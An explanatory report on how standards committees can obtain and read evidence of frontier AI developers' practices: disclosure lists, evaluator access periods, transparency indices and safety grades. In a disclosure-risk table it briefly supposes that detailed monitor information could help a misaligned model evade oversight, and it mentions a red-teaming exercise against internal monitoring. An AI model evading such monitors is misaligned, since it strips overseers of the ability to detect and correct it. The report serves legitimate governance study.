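# How standards bodies can obtain evidence on frontier AI developers' practices

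## Who writes standards for frontier AI, and why they lack evidence

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to do something, precise enough that many organisations can follow it and an outsider can check whether they have. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) use the word only for documents that have expert consensus and the approval of a recognised body. Standards exist for shipping containers, medical devices and information security, and in the past few years several organisations have started to write them for frontier AI, the general-purpose AI models that are currently at or near the highest level of capability. Frontier developers are the few companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

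Writing a useful standard requires knowing what competent people in the field already do. For frontier AI, that means knowing how developers assess a model's risks, test it, decide whether to release it and monitor it afterwards. "Practices" here means what staff actually do, which may differ from company policy. Most of this knowledge is held by a handful of firms, and the organisations that want it for a standard have very different means of getting it.

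### The bodies and what they can do

Formal standards organisations bring people together to write standards, but they cannot compel anyone to take part or provide information. ISO and IEC run a joint AI committee, SC 42, in which national delegations negotiate texts and each country has one vote. Its April 2026 meeting in Singapore drew more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Europe has three standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose standards can acquire a special status in EU law. The IEEE, an engineers' association, also writes standards. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of IEEE 7001, on testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. If a developer sends no engineer to a committee and answers no questions, the committee writes the standard without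 the developer's input.

Government institutes can negotiate with developers for access to their models. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Slides from NIST (2026) list voluntary agreements for access to models before release among the agency's tasks, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits an executive order that has federal agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. NIST also prepares "zero drafts", preliminary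 texts that it plans to hand to a formal standards organisation after rounds of public comment (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that such institutes are especially well suited to standards work because they combine technical staff, government standing and the ability to convene a national industry. That holds only as long as governments let them work and publish, because drafting committees cannot use findings that an institute keeps to itself. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), from the same agency,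 added that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Regulators can compel developers to provide evidence. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, may demand documents and answers from a developer. In the United States, the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states that had enacted statutes on frontier AI safety frameworks by August 2026. But regulators seldom draft technical standards. They commission them or refer to them in their rules, so the body that can obtain evidence is usually not the one that writes the standard, and what a developer tells a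 regulator in confidence does not automatically reach the standards committee.

Industry groups are closest to the evidence, because their members produce it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, draws on its member firms' expertise when it comments on government drafts. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), for example, responds to a planned standard on testing and evaluation. In June 2026 the Forum's director backed a formal American project, INCITS 594202x, to develop a framework for managing the risks specific to frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like the self-regulatory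 authority that oversees American brokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* also reported that the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere had accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Besides this concern about competition, there is a difficulty with evidence, because the firms that could best document current practice are the ones a standard would bind.

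### Tests, processes and codes

A product test standard specifies how to measure a property of a system, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results. ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore has proposed, would do this for generative AI. It covers benchmarking (running a model on a fixed set of tasks) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make it misbehave). Drafters of such a standard need test methods and need to know how much results vary when someone else repeats the test.

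A process standard covers how an organisation works. EN 18286, for example, sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. An auditor could check much of it from procedures and records, without running a model. To write such a standard, drafters have to find out who decides what inside a company, what information they use, and whether their decisions leave a record.

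A code of practice is a set of commitments written for a particular law or sector, usually faster and less formally than a standard. The EU has one for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. A European standard can go further by giving a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take a company that follows it to meet the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard has this effect once the Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. An error in such a standard, such as a test that competent evaluators no longer use, then becomes part of what authorities accept as evidence of compliance.

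### What developers put in writing

Outsiders usually start from the developers' own documents. A system card comes with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out, ahead of any particular model, which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do at given danger levels. A risk report presents the developer's argument, with evidence, about how large a given risk currently is. Internal deployment means the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. It often starts well before the public can use the model, when there may be no system card to read.

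Safety frameworks are new. When the UK government asked companies to publish their safety policies in 2023, its accompanying document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, acknowledged that practice was still evolving. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO's risk management standards. The frameworks included elements missing from the general standards, such as capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards) and channels for reporting serious incidents, but they were weaker on fundamentals. They often did not state explicitly what the developer means by risk, why it set a threshold at a given level, or how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. Most were vague about whether the people responsible for managing risk have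 the resources to do it, or did not address this at all.

Developers still decided how much to disclose, and some reserved the right in their frameworks to redact information. This is awkward for people drafting standards, because the reasoning behind a threshold is more useful to them than the threshold itself.

### Why the knowledge does not reach the drafters

Standards committees have expertise on risk in general, and other industries have used ISO's methods for decades. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found their application to frontier AI comparatively limited. A committee cannot easily adapt these methods without knowing what happens inside the few developers that train such models. Those developers have little reason to volunteer that information, especially when it would show that a test was hurried or a safeguard came late.

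The slow pace of standard-setting widens the evidence gap. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), and ISO then reviews it every five years. Developers update models and change their tests within months. In the EU, the Commission requested AI standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, and in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's timeline. EN 18286 came out in July 2026, more than three years after the request, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force from 14 October.

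To speed up standards development, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it succeeds at the open enquiry stage (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). When a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry wait for the next version. Someone who first presents good evidence about current practice at the enquiry may therefore be too late to change that draft.

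The small number of frontier developers also limits what a survey can show. Ziosi and colleagues could cover the most established safety frameworks by reading five. If a survey of the same five companies found that four commission outside tests before release, "80 per cent" would be correct but nearly useless, because one company changing its practice would move the figure by twenty points. The companies also differ in how central frontier AI is to their business. It is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI, but one line among many at Google, Microsoft and Meta. Respondents are hard to keep anonymous, too. A summary that mentions a respondent whose plans go to a "Long-Term Benefit Trust" identifies Anthropic, but without such details readers can't learn how the arrangement works.

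### Can anyone standardise the frontier?

Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, examined whether these problems mean formal bodies should leave frontier AI alone. They conducted 50 semi-structured interviews, which cover prepared topics but leave room to digress. They had little choice of method, because many standards organisations do not publish who proposed or drafted a text, and no public dataset records which companies adopt which standards. People who write standards have an interest in there being more of them, so the researchers interviewed people from competing institutions, such as business consortia, and users in government and companies, as well as people who write standards in the traditional organisations.

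Their case study examined fairness in large language models, specifically whether a standard can help prevent harmful bias. Interviewees thought well of the formal standards organisations' reputation and procedures and agreed that standards could play some part, but they also described four problems.

Few companies adopt international AI standards, with the exception of ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. Many interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents. Fairness involves questions of values, which technical committees have little practice in settling. One interviewee noted that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to deploy in the UK. Large technology companies are influential in the process, while civil society, small firms and the Global South are thinly represented. One interviewee said it takes over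 18 months to feel at ease in the process. The technology also changes faster than committees can reach consensus, so even a certificate might lose its value soon after it is issued.

Interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees. They gave a plausible explanation. Internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect, but an AI model works without a standard on the harm it may do to others. The people who know most about frontier practice therefore had little reason to spend years learning committee procedure, and they put their effort into quicker venues.

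Roberts and Ziosi recommend that formal standards organisations write process and management standards on "trailing-edge" matters, where practice has settled. "Leading-edge" specifications, such as methods for testing the newest models, should be left to consortia and government institutes with which the formal organisations form partnerships. Links with the institutes appeared weak at the time. Roberts and Ziosi reject replacing the formal organisations with newer bodies. Without outside pressure, companies have weak incentives to write robust standards on harm to others, and the formal organisations can help to supply that pressure through their ties to regulators and certification. They also reject simply speeding up the formal organisations, because haste would erode the consensus procedures that give their work its standing.

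Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their fairness case is representative. The problem of values probably matters less for a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, for example, while the problems of speed and absent developers apply more easily beyond fairness. An ISO research grant funded the work, but the paper advises ISO to stay away from the frontier, which a sponsor is unlikely to have wanted. Since May 2025, the INCITS project has taken a formal standards committee directly into frontier risk, with the Frontier Model Forum's support. However, a risk management framework is closer to the process standards that Roberts and Ziosi favour than to a test specification.

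Even their modest division of labour requires evidence of what companies do, because somebody has to establish which practices have settled and which only look settled in the published frameworks.

### Routes to evidence

Few standards bodies can use every route in the table below, and some routes are still being developed. NIST and two American security agencies asked developers only in October 2026 to voluntarily share incidents and near-misses involving AI agents with CAISSI, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

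| Route | Who can use it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Anyone | What a developer claims to do and chose, or had, to disclose; seldom whether staff did it |
| Consultation, including committees and surveys | Any standards body; developers may decline | How developers describe their practice, and what they think feasible in a draft |
| Formal request for information | Regulators with a legal basis | Internal documents and answers that a company would not volunteer, on the points the regulator thought to raise |
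| Model test | Government institutes and outside evaluators by agreement; anyone, with less access, after public release | How a model and its safeguards behave under the conditions of the test; little about how the company decides |
| Inside review or audit | Outside experts whom the developer admits or the law requires | Whether records, systems and staff accounts match the stated policy, as far as access allows |
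| Incident or staff report | Bodies with a reporting channel; anyone, once a report is public | Where practice failed or departed from policy in a particular case; not how common such cases are |

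## Turning a draft requirement into questions that evidence can answer

A drafting committee usually starts from a proposed sentence, such as "a senior manager shall approve each release on the basis of an adequate risk assessment". If the committee asked developers whether they complied with it, nearly all would say yes, because nobody has defined what would count as non-compliance. So the first step is to break the clause into its parts, before choosing how to obtain evidence.

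### From clause to record

The approval clause contains at least three claims about practice: a written assessment exists before release, the manager has read it, and the manager can refuse. For each claim, the drafter looks for an observable fact, such as that the approval is dated after the assessment, or that a manager delayed or refused a release in the past two years. Whether the manager took the assessment seriously is not observable. A useful test comes from the UK government, which in 2023 advised developers to tie their risk thresholds to specific observations on which several people with the same information would agree.

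The drafter then names the record that would show the fact and finds out who holds it. Here the record might be a dated approval in the company's release system. The developer holds it, but someone else may hold a close substitute. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice (European Commission, 2025), signatories send the AI Office a report that describes how they decided to proceed with a model. They can redact it only where national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary. A standards committee that knows the full report exists can still ask the developer for the relevant paragraph, which is already written.

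The last step is to choose the least intrusive method that can still establish the fact. Reading a system card requires nothing from the developer, but it won't show whether a manager read the assessment before signing. Inspecting the release system might, but few standards bodies could arrange that, and a redacted approval form with two dates left visible would establish the order of events just as well. Refusals are also easier to interpret when the request is small, since a developer would struggle to justify withholding two dates as a trade secret.

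Vague words such as "adequate" need to be split further. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises people who test models to first decide why they are measuring something, then define it precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately. This advice also works well for draft requirements. "Adequate access", for example, has components, and a developer may provide plenty of one but little of another.

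### Lists of what developers could share

Outsiders often don't know which facts a developer has on file. Two papers provide starting lists, one for the period before and during training and the other for internal deployment.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight items that a company could share before a large training run:

- the expected start and end dates
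- the expected amount of computation
- a description of the training data
- the capability level the company expects, and whether it approaches a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training
- the location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster
- physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures
- which internal and external teams will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

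The choice of recipient follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies share information with the public by default. Where publication would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, they share the details with trusted actors such as their home government. With security, for example, the public could learn whether a company considers its protection sufficient, while the government learns what the protection consists of. Publishing a cluster's location might help an attacker, but Belfield notes that very large clusters are increasingly hard to hide. Dates, computation and expected capability are harder cases, because disclosing them could reveal costs and release plans to competitors. For these items the paper says only that companies must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, so it gives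 a standards body no ready answer on the information developers are most likely to withhold.

Belfield also suggests a simple consistency check. Training time, computation and data should be roughly in proportion to one another and to the expected capability, so figures that don't fit together are a reason to ask more. Belfield was too optimistic in expecting little resistance to questions about testing teams, on the grounds that companies later name them in system cards. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared external testing at eight companies and found that Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers individually and that xAI did not name its testers at all.

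*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers the models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. It includes models that the public can also use. A draft clause limited to unreleased models would miss a released one that writes training code. The paper proposes a high-level public report, with the sensitive details going privately to regulators or to trusted third parties such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

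| Category | Example of a question | For the public | For regulators or trusted third parties | Main risks of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones, for instance in cyber-offence? | Broad differences, benchmark scores | Detailed allocation of computing power; model family, until a short delay has passed | Reveals research strategy; may push competitors to speed up |
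| Usage | Do models work without human steering for minutes, hours or days? | Kinds of task | Specific pipelines and degree of autonomy | Reveals workflows; attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | How did the developer stress-test its safeguards? | Redacted or general account | Details of monitors and classifiers | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them |
| Governance | Which uses does the developer prohibit? | Summary of rules and reporting channels | Who has access; details of audits | Exposes weak processes; may discourage a company from examining itself closely |

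For developers that cannot answer everything, Charnock and colleagues prioritise four questions: which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it would respond, how internal capabilities differ from public ones, which mitigations are in place, and what share of training pipeline changes a human expert reviews and how. The last is the most useful to a drafter because the answer is a number, although they concede that it may belong in a private report. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

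Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can hardly check such a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published statements leave a record that regulators can use later. But a false statement is risky only if someone can eventually check it against the facts.

### Four questions about the same practice

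These lists would mostly produce developers' descriptions of their own arrangements. Such descriptions are good evidence that a policy exists, but much weaker evidence of whether staff follow it, whether it works, or whether other developers could follow it at reasonable cost. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Suppose a committee wants developers to monitor the AI agents that write code inside the company.

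**Does a policy exist?** A dated document with a named owner is enough to show that it does. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for model providers start with version-controlled policies, followed by formal sign-off by leadership and staff training logs. Even a complete training log shows only that staff heard about the policy.

**Do staff follow the policy?** The committee needs records of the work itself, such as a sample of alerts showing who looked at each one and when. The sample should include the weeks before a rushed release, when people are most likely to skip steps. Engineers may also review every alert out of habit, without a written policy, and stop when the person who cared about it leaves.

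**Does the monitoring work?** To find out, someone has to try to defeat it. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who had checked only that the monitoring was running and that staff handled its alerts could have reported no problems.

**Could others follow it at reasonable cost?** Answering this requires data on staff hours, computing bills and the number of false alarms staff must read, preferably from a company smaller than the one that invented the practice. The literature on this is thin. Charnock and colleagues did not analyse the cost of reporting, though they expect most of it to fall in the initial set-up. Belfield argues that documentation costs little compared with a frontier training run. That is plausible, but carrying out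 a practice usually costs more than documenting it. The European Commission's text lets smaller companies report in less detail and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations, so its drafters evidently expected the burden to vary with size.

### A worked clause: time and access for external evaluators

Suppose the draft reads: "Before release, the developer shall give external evaluators adequate time and access." Its purpose is presumably to let outsiders find dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards while the developer can still act on the findings. Given that purpose, it matters whether the developer received the evaluators' findings before deciding on release, while the number of meetings they held hardly matters.

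| Question | Record that would show it | Who holds it | Least intrusive route |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many working days did the evaluator have a usable model before the release decision? | Access log and dated decision | Evaluator has the log; developer has both | Evaluator's published report, then one question about the dates |
| Which version did it test? | Version identifiers in the test logs and at release | Both | System card, then a request for the identifiers |
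| Were the safeguards on or off? | Access agreement or account settings | Both | Evaluator's report, then a question to the evaluator |
| Which documents did it receive? | Index of files supplied | Both | A request for the index, without the files |
| What may it publish, and who can veto it? | Publication clause in the contract | Both | A request for that clause or a blank template |

The evaluator appears in every row. It has its own copies of most of these records and less reason than the developer to make the arrangement look generous, but its contract may stop it from sharing the records.

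The phrase "before release" needs a separate question about whether testing finished before internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute recorded that outside testers finished their work on OpenAI's GPT-5 after the company had deployed it widely to its own staff, while xAI reported that it had completed tests of Grok-4 before broad internal deployment. If the committee is worried about internal use as well as public release, the clause needs to cover both explicitly.

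#### What the EU code treats as adequate

The European Commission's text gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. In that time the team has to design or adapt its tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The example applies to model evaluation teams in general, and a separate provision extends the same conditions to independent external evaluators. The same appendix also suggests 20 business days for a developer's public call for evaluators, which is a separate period. A developer may go without external evaluation if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluators.

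The code is more detailed but less definite on access. Evaluators should get, as appropriate, the model's internal signals and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "if it exists". They should also get enough computing power and engineering support, and relevant information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user input), training data and past test results. The developer may not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. Developers attach available external reports to their own report for the AI Office, in a way that leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings. This does not give an evaluator a general right to publish when its contract forbids it.

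Twenty business days is four working weeks, which can be roughly compared with the Future of Life Institute's figures. The longest continuous access that OpenAI gave any outside evaluator before releasing GPT-5 was more than two weeks and at most three, so it fell short. Google DeepMind's longest for Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three weeks and at most five, so it may or may not have reached four. xAI reported more than five weeks but named no evaluators, so outsiders cannot easily confirm the figure. These are maximums, so other evaluators may have had less time. The models are from 2025, and practice may have changed since. The entry for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned", which does not mean that nobody tested their models.

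Industry accounts need similar care. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described how its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate". A drafter can record that as a claim that such assessments take place, but cannot tell from it how often the firms find them appropriate.

#### An evidence table

The three developers below are invented. "Known" means the drafter has seen a record or the evaluator has independently confirmed the fact. "Claimed" means only the developer has said so. "Missing" means the drafter has no answer. A serious grading of sources would use more labels, but these three are enough to plan the next request.

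| Question | Developer A (invented) | Developer B (invented) | Developer C (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days before the release decision | Known: 22, from the evaluator's log | Claimed: "about four weeks" | Missing |
| Version | Known: early version for 8 days, release candidate for 14 | Claimed: final version | Claimed: "a pre-release model" |
| Safeguards | Known: off for biology and cyber tests | Missing | Missing |
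| Documents | Claimed: system prompt and past results | Claimed: "all relevant materials" | Missing |
| Publication | Known: allowed after a review for secrets | Known: only with the developer's consent | Missing |

Developer A passes the 20-day mark, but its evaluator had the release candidate for only 14 days. The committee would miss this if the clause counted days without naming the version. B's "about four weeks" might run from the day both sides signed the contract and include a first week lost to setting up accounts. The committee can learn almost nothing about C's practice from C's column, and should not read it as a series of failures.

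The publication row may need splitting again. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators did not need approval to publish tests they ran on a released model, but did need it for work done before release. Another question is what an evaluator may publish besides its results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends enough disclosure for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, which is impossible if the contract lets the evaluator publish its findings but not its methods.

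With this evidence, the committee could redraft: "Before deciding on public release, the developer shall give each external evaluator at least 20 working days of access, counted from the first day on which the evaluator can run its tests, including at least [number] days with the release candidate. Where a version without safeguards exists, the evaluator shall be able to test it. The developer shall record the dates, versions and documents supplied." The table shows that one developer managed 20 days, but not that this is common or that a small company could do the same. The number in brackets stays open until evaluators say how much of their work they have to repeat on the final version.

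### When to stop

A standards body has enough evidence when a further answer would not change the clause. Similarly, France's national institute for AI evaluation advises model evaluators who have limited time, computing power, access and expertise to first establish which results matter for a decision, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute.

Before each new request, the drafter can write down how the clause would read under each plausible answer. If B's "about four weeks" turned out to be 18 working days, or 21, the clause would stay the same, because the committee already has the code's figure and a developer that exceeded it. The drafter therefore doesn't need to ask B again. C's missing answer about safeguards is worth pursuing, because if C never made a version without them, the committee has to decide whether "where such a version exists" is a fair exception or encourages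 developers never to make one.

The committee will not be able to get every answer that could change the clause. If no evaluator will say how much testing it has to repeat, the committee can make the number of days a recommendation for now and keep the requirement to record dates and versions, so that there is evidence to use in the next revision. The stopping rule is also open to abuse, because a committee that has already made up its mind can claim that no answer would change the text. Writing the alternative wordings before the evidence comes in makes it harder for the committee to hide that it had already decided.

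## Reading what developers publish and what the law makes them disclose

A committee can answer some of its questions without contacting anyone, because system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports are free to read. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish some of this material. But developers choose nearly every word of these documents, so the committee needs a way of reading them that gives a polished document no more weight than a dull one.

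### Coding documents against fixed questions

Coding documents means answering the same questions, in the same categories, for every developer. The committee fixes the questions before anyone starts reading, lists the documents to search for each company, and saves dated copies because developers revise their documents. Published text alone can support only the labels "claimed" and "missing", so coders need finer categories.

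| Code | When to use it | Invented example, on access for external evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | The text gives a fact that someone could check | "The evaluator had the release candidate for 14 working days" |
| General | The text claims the practice without checkable detail | "External experts tested the model before launch" |
| Denied | The text says the developer does not do it | "We commissioned no outside tests for this model" |
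| Withheld | The text shows that the developer removed the detail | A blacked-out line under "evaluator access" |
| Silent | Both coders searched every listed document and found nothing | No mention of evaluators |
| Not applicable | The question does not fit the case | A question about expert graders, when software marked the answers |

A developer marked "silent" has disclosed nothing about a practice but may still follow it. If two of six developers report giving evaluators at least 20 working days and the other four don't address the question, the true share could be anything from a third to all of them. A table that recorded those four as "no" would present a third as fact.

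In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the scoring is, because two people who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance. Before the companies replied, the average score was about 31 out of 100, and two scorers answering "yes" at random 31 per cent of the time would agree on about 57 per cent of decisions (0.31² + 0.69²). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or roughly 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, which is respectable but suggests that the scoring still depends a good deal on judgement.

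Disagreements between readers are worth recording. If two careful readers cannot agree whether a system card describes "meaningful" outside testing, auditors won't agree either, and the committee should reword the clause.

The coders then send each developer its results. In the exercise by Wan and colleagues, companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Part of such a rise can come from new disclosure, so a committee should keep the coding from before and after the developer replies.

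Even a careful search of public documents can miss relevant information. Six of the 13 companies sent no report, so the researchers searched public documents both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information they had found on 8. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, and people had to check every one. If one person searches a company's documents and records "silent", that is therefore weak evidence even that the documents lack the information.

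Risk reports need slightly different treatment because they contain an argument. Coders can record each claim separately, along with its evidence and whether an outsider can see that evidence. They code a conclusion as "general" if it depends on an unpublished internal test, however confidently it is worded.

### What developers leave out

The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because companies disclosed less and partly because the index changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Changes at individual companies are therefore better evidence that disclosure declined. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Participation also fell, from 14 companies submitting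 reports in 2024 to 7 of the 23 that the researchers approached in 2025, and one company said its team was too busy.

Comparisons within 2025 are safer, since every company faced the same questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored in between. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information about what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Companies published many test results but often described the method in too little detail for an outsider to repeat the test. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

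A high score means that a company disclosed a lot, not that its practices are good. IBM's result suggests that a commercial developer can answer nearly all of these questions. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and releases its model's weights openly, so it may have had less to lose by answering than OpenAI would.

Developers can also report on their own practices through a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs on behalf of the G7 countries. The questionnaire covers how organisations apply a code of conduct for advanced AI. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round in 2025 produced 25 reports. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that reported. The finding of growing transparency efforts is compatible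 with the poor scores in the transparency index, because companies that report voluntarily can skip questions they would rather not answer.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI. It wanted broader participation, especially from small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). By the end of November it had listed 35 reports dated 2026, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also from the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Anyone citing the share of "AI organisations" that test their models should first exclude those that don't build any. Pledges are also a poor guide to who will report. By the May launch, more than 50 organisations had promised a report, including Mistral AI, but none from Mistral AI had been listed by the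 end of November.

The OECD does not review or verify what organisations submit, and it tells them to leave out confidential information. The reports are most useful for following one developer over time, because the OECD invites annual updates. If an answer was specific in 2025 and vague in 2026, the committee can ask the developer why it changed.

### Policies in common, and grades

Safety frameworks are easier to compare than system cards because they cover similar ground. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them and identifies shared components, including capability thresholds. A drafter looking for settled practice might begin there, but the comparison covers only companies that have published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not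 published a framework by December 2025. An element found in all twelve policies would therefore not be universal among the companies that promised to write one.

Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. METR last updated its comparison in December 2025, when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2. By the following summer Anthropic had moved to version 3.0, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called on it to restore the commitment to pause that it had weakened. The index also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for similar retreats. A standard that copied a pause clause from the 2025 frameworks would have recorded a practice that developers were about to weaken.

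For this edition the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the domains that matched their expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains.

| Company | Grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Answered the survey |
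|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more likely to answer surveys, or their answers may have given the reviewers more to credit. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. Some indicators have little to do with risk management. In the information-sharing domain, for example, reviewers saw whether a company had answered the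 institute's own survey and whether it had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

The letter grades are therefore little use for drafting standards. The evidence behind them is more helpful, because the institute publishes it by company and marks which facts come from survey answers. The 2026 survey also asked about financial and governance ties between developers and their external evaluators, which system cards may not mention.

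### What a reader needs to know about a biology test

OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave a score of 59 per cent on a virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, ran a harder version that requires picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier version may have hit its ceiling, and a reader who saw only those scores could conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

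McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a reporting standard to help readers catch this kind of problem. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which capability and which kind of misuse the test concerns, what result would raise or rule out concern, and a sample question with an answer
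- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are and of what type, who or what marked the answers, and how well the graders agreed
- **Elicitation**, the effort to get the model's best performance: the exact version, the safeguards in place, and the techniques used
- **Performance:** typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how human experts scored and how the testers recruited them, or why a human comparison would not work
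- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, expected near-term progress, the time allowed for interpreting results before deployment, and any notable disagreements

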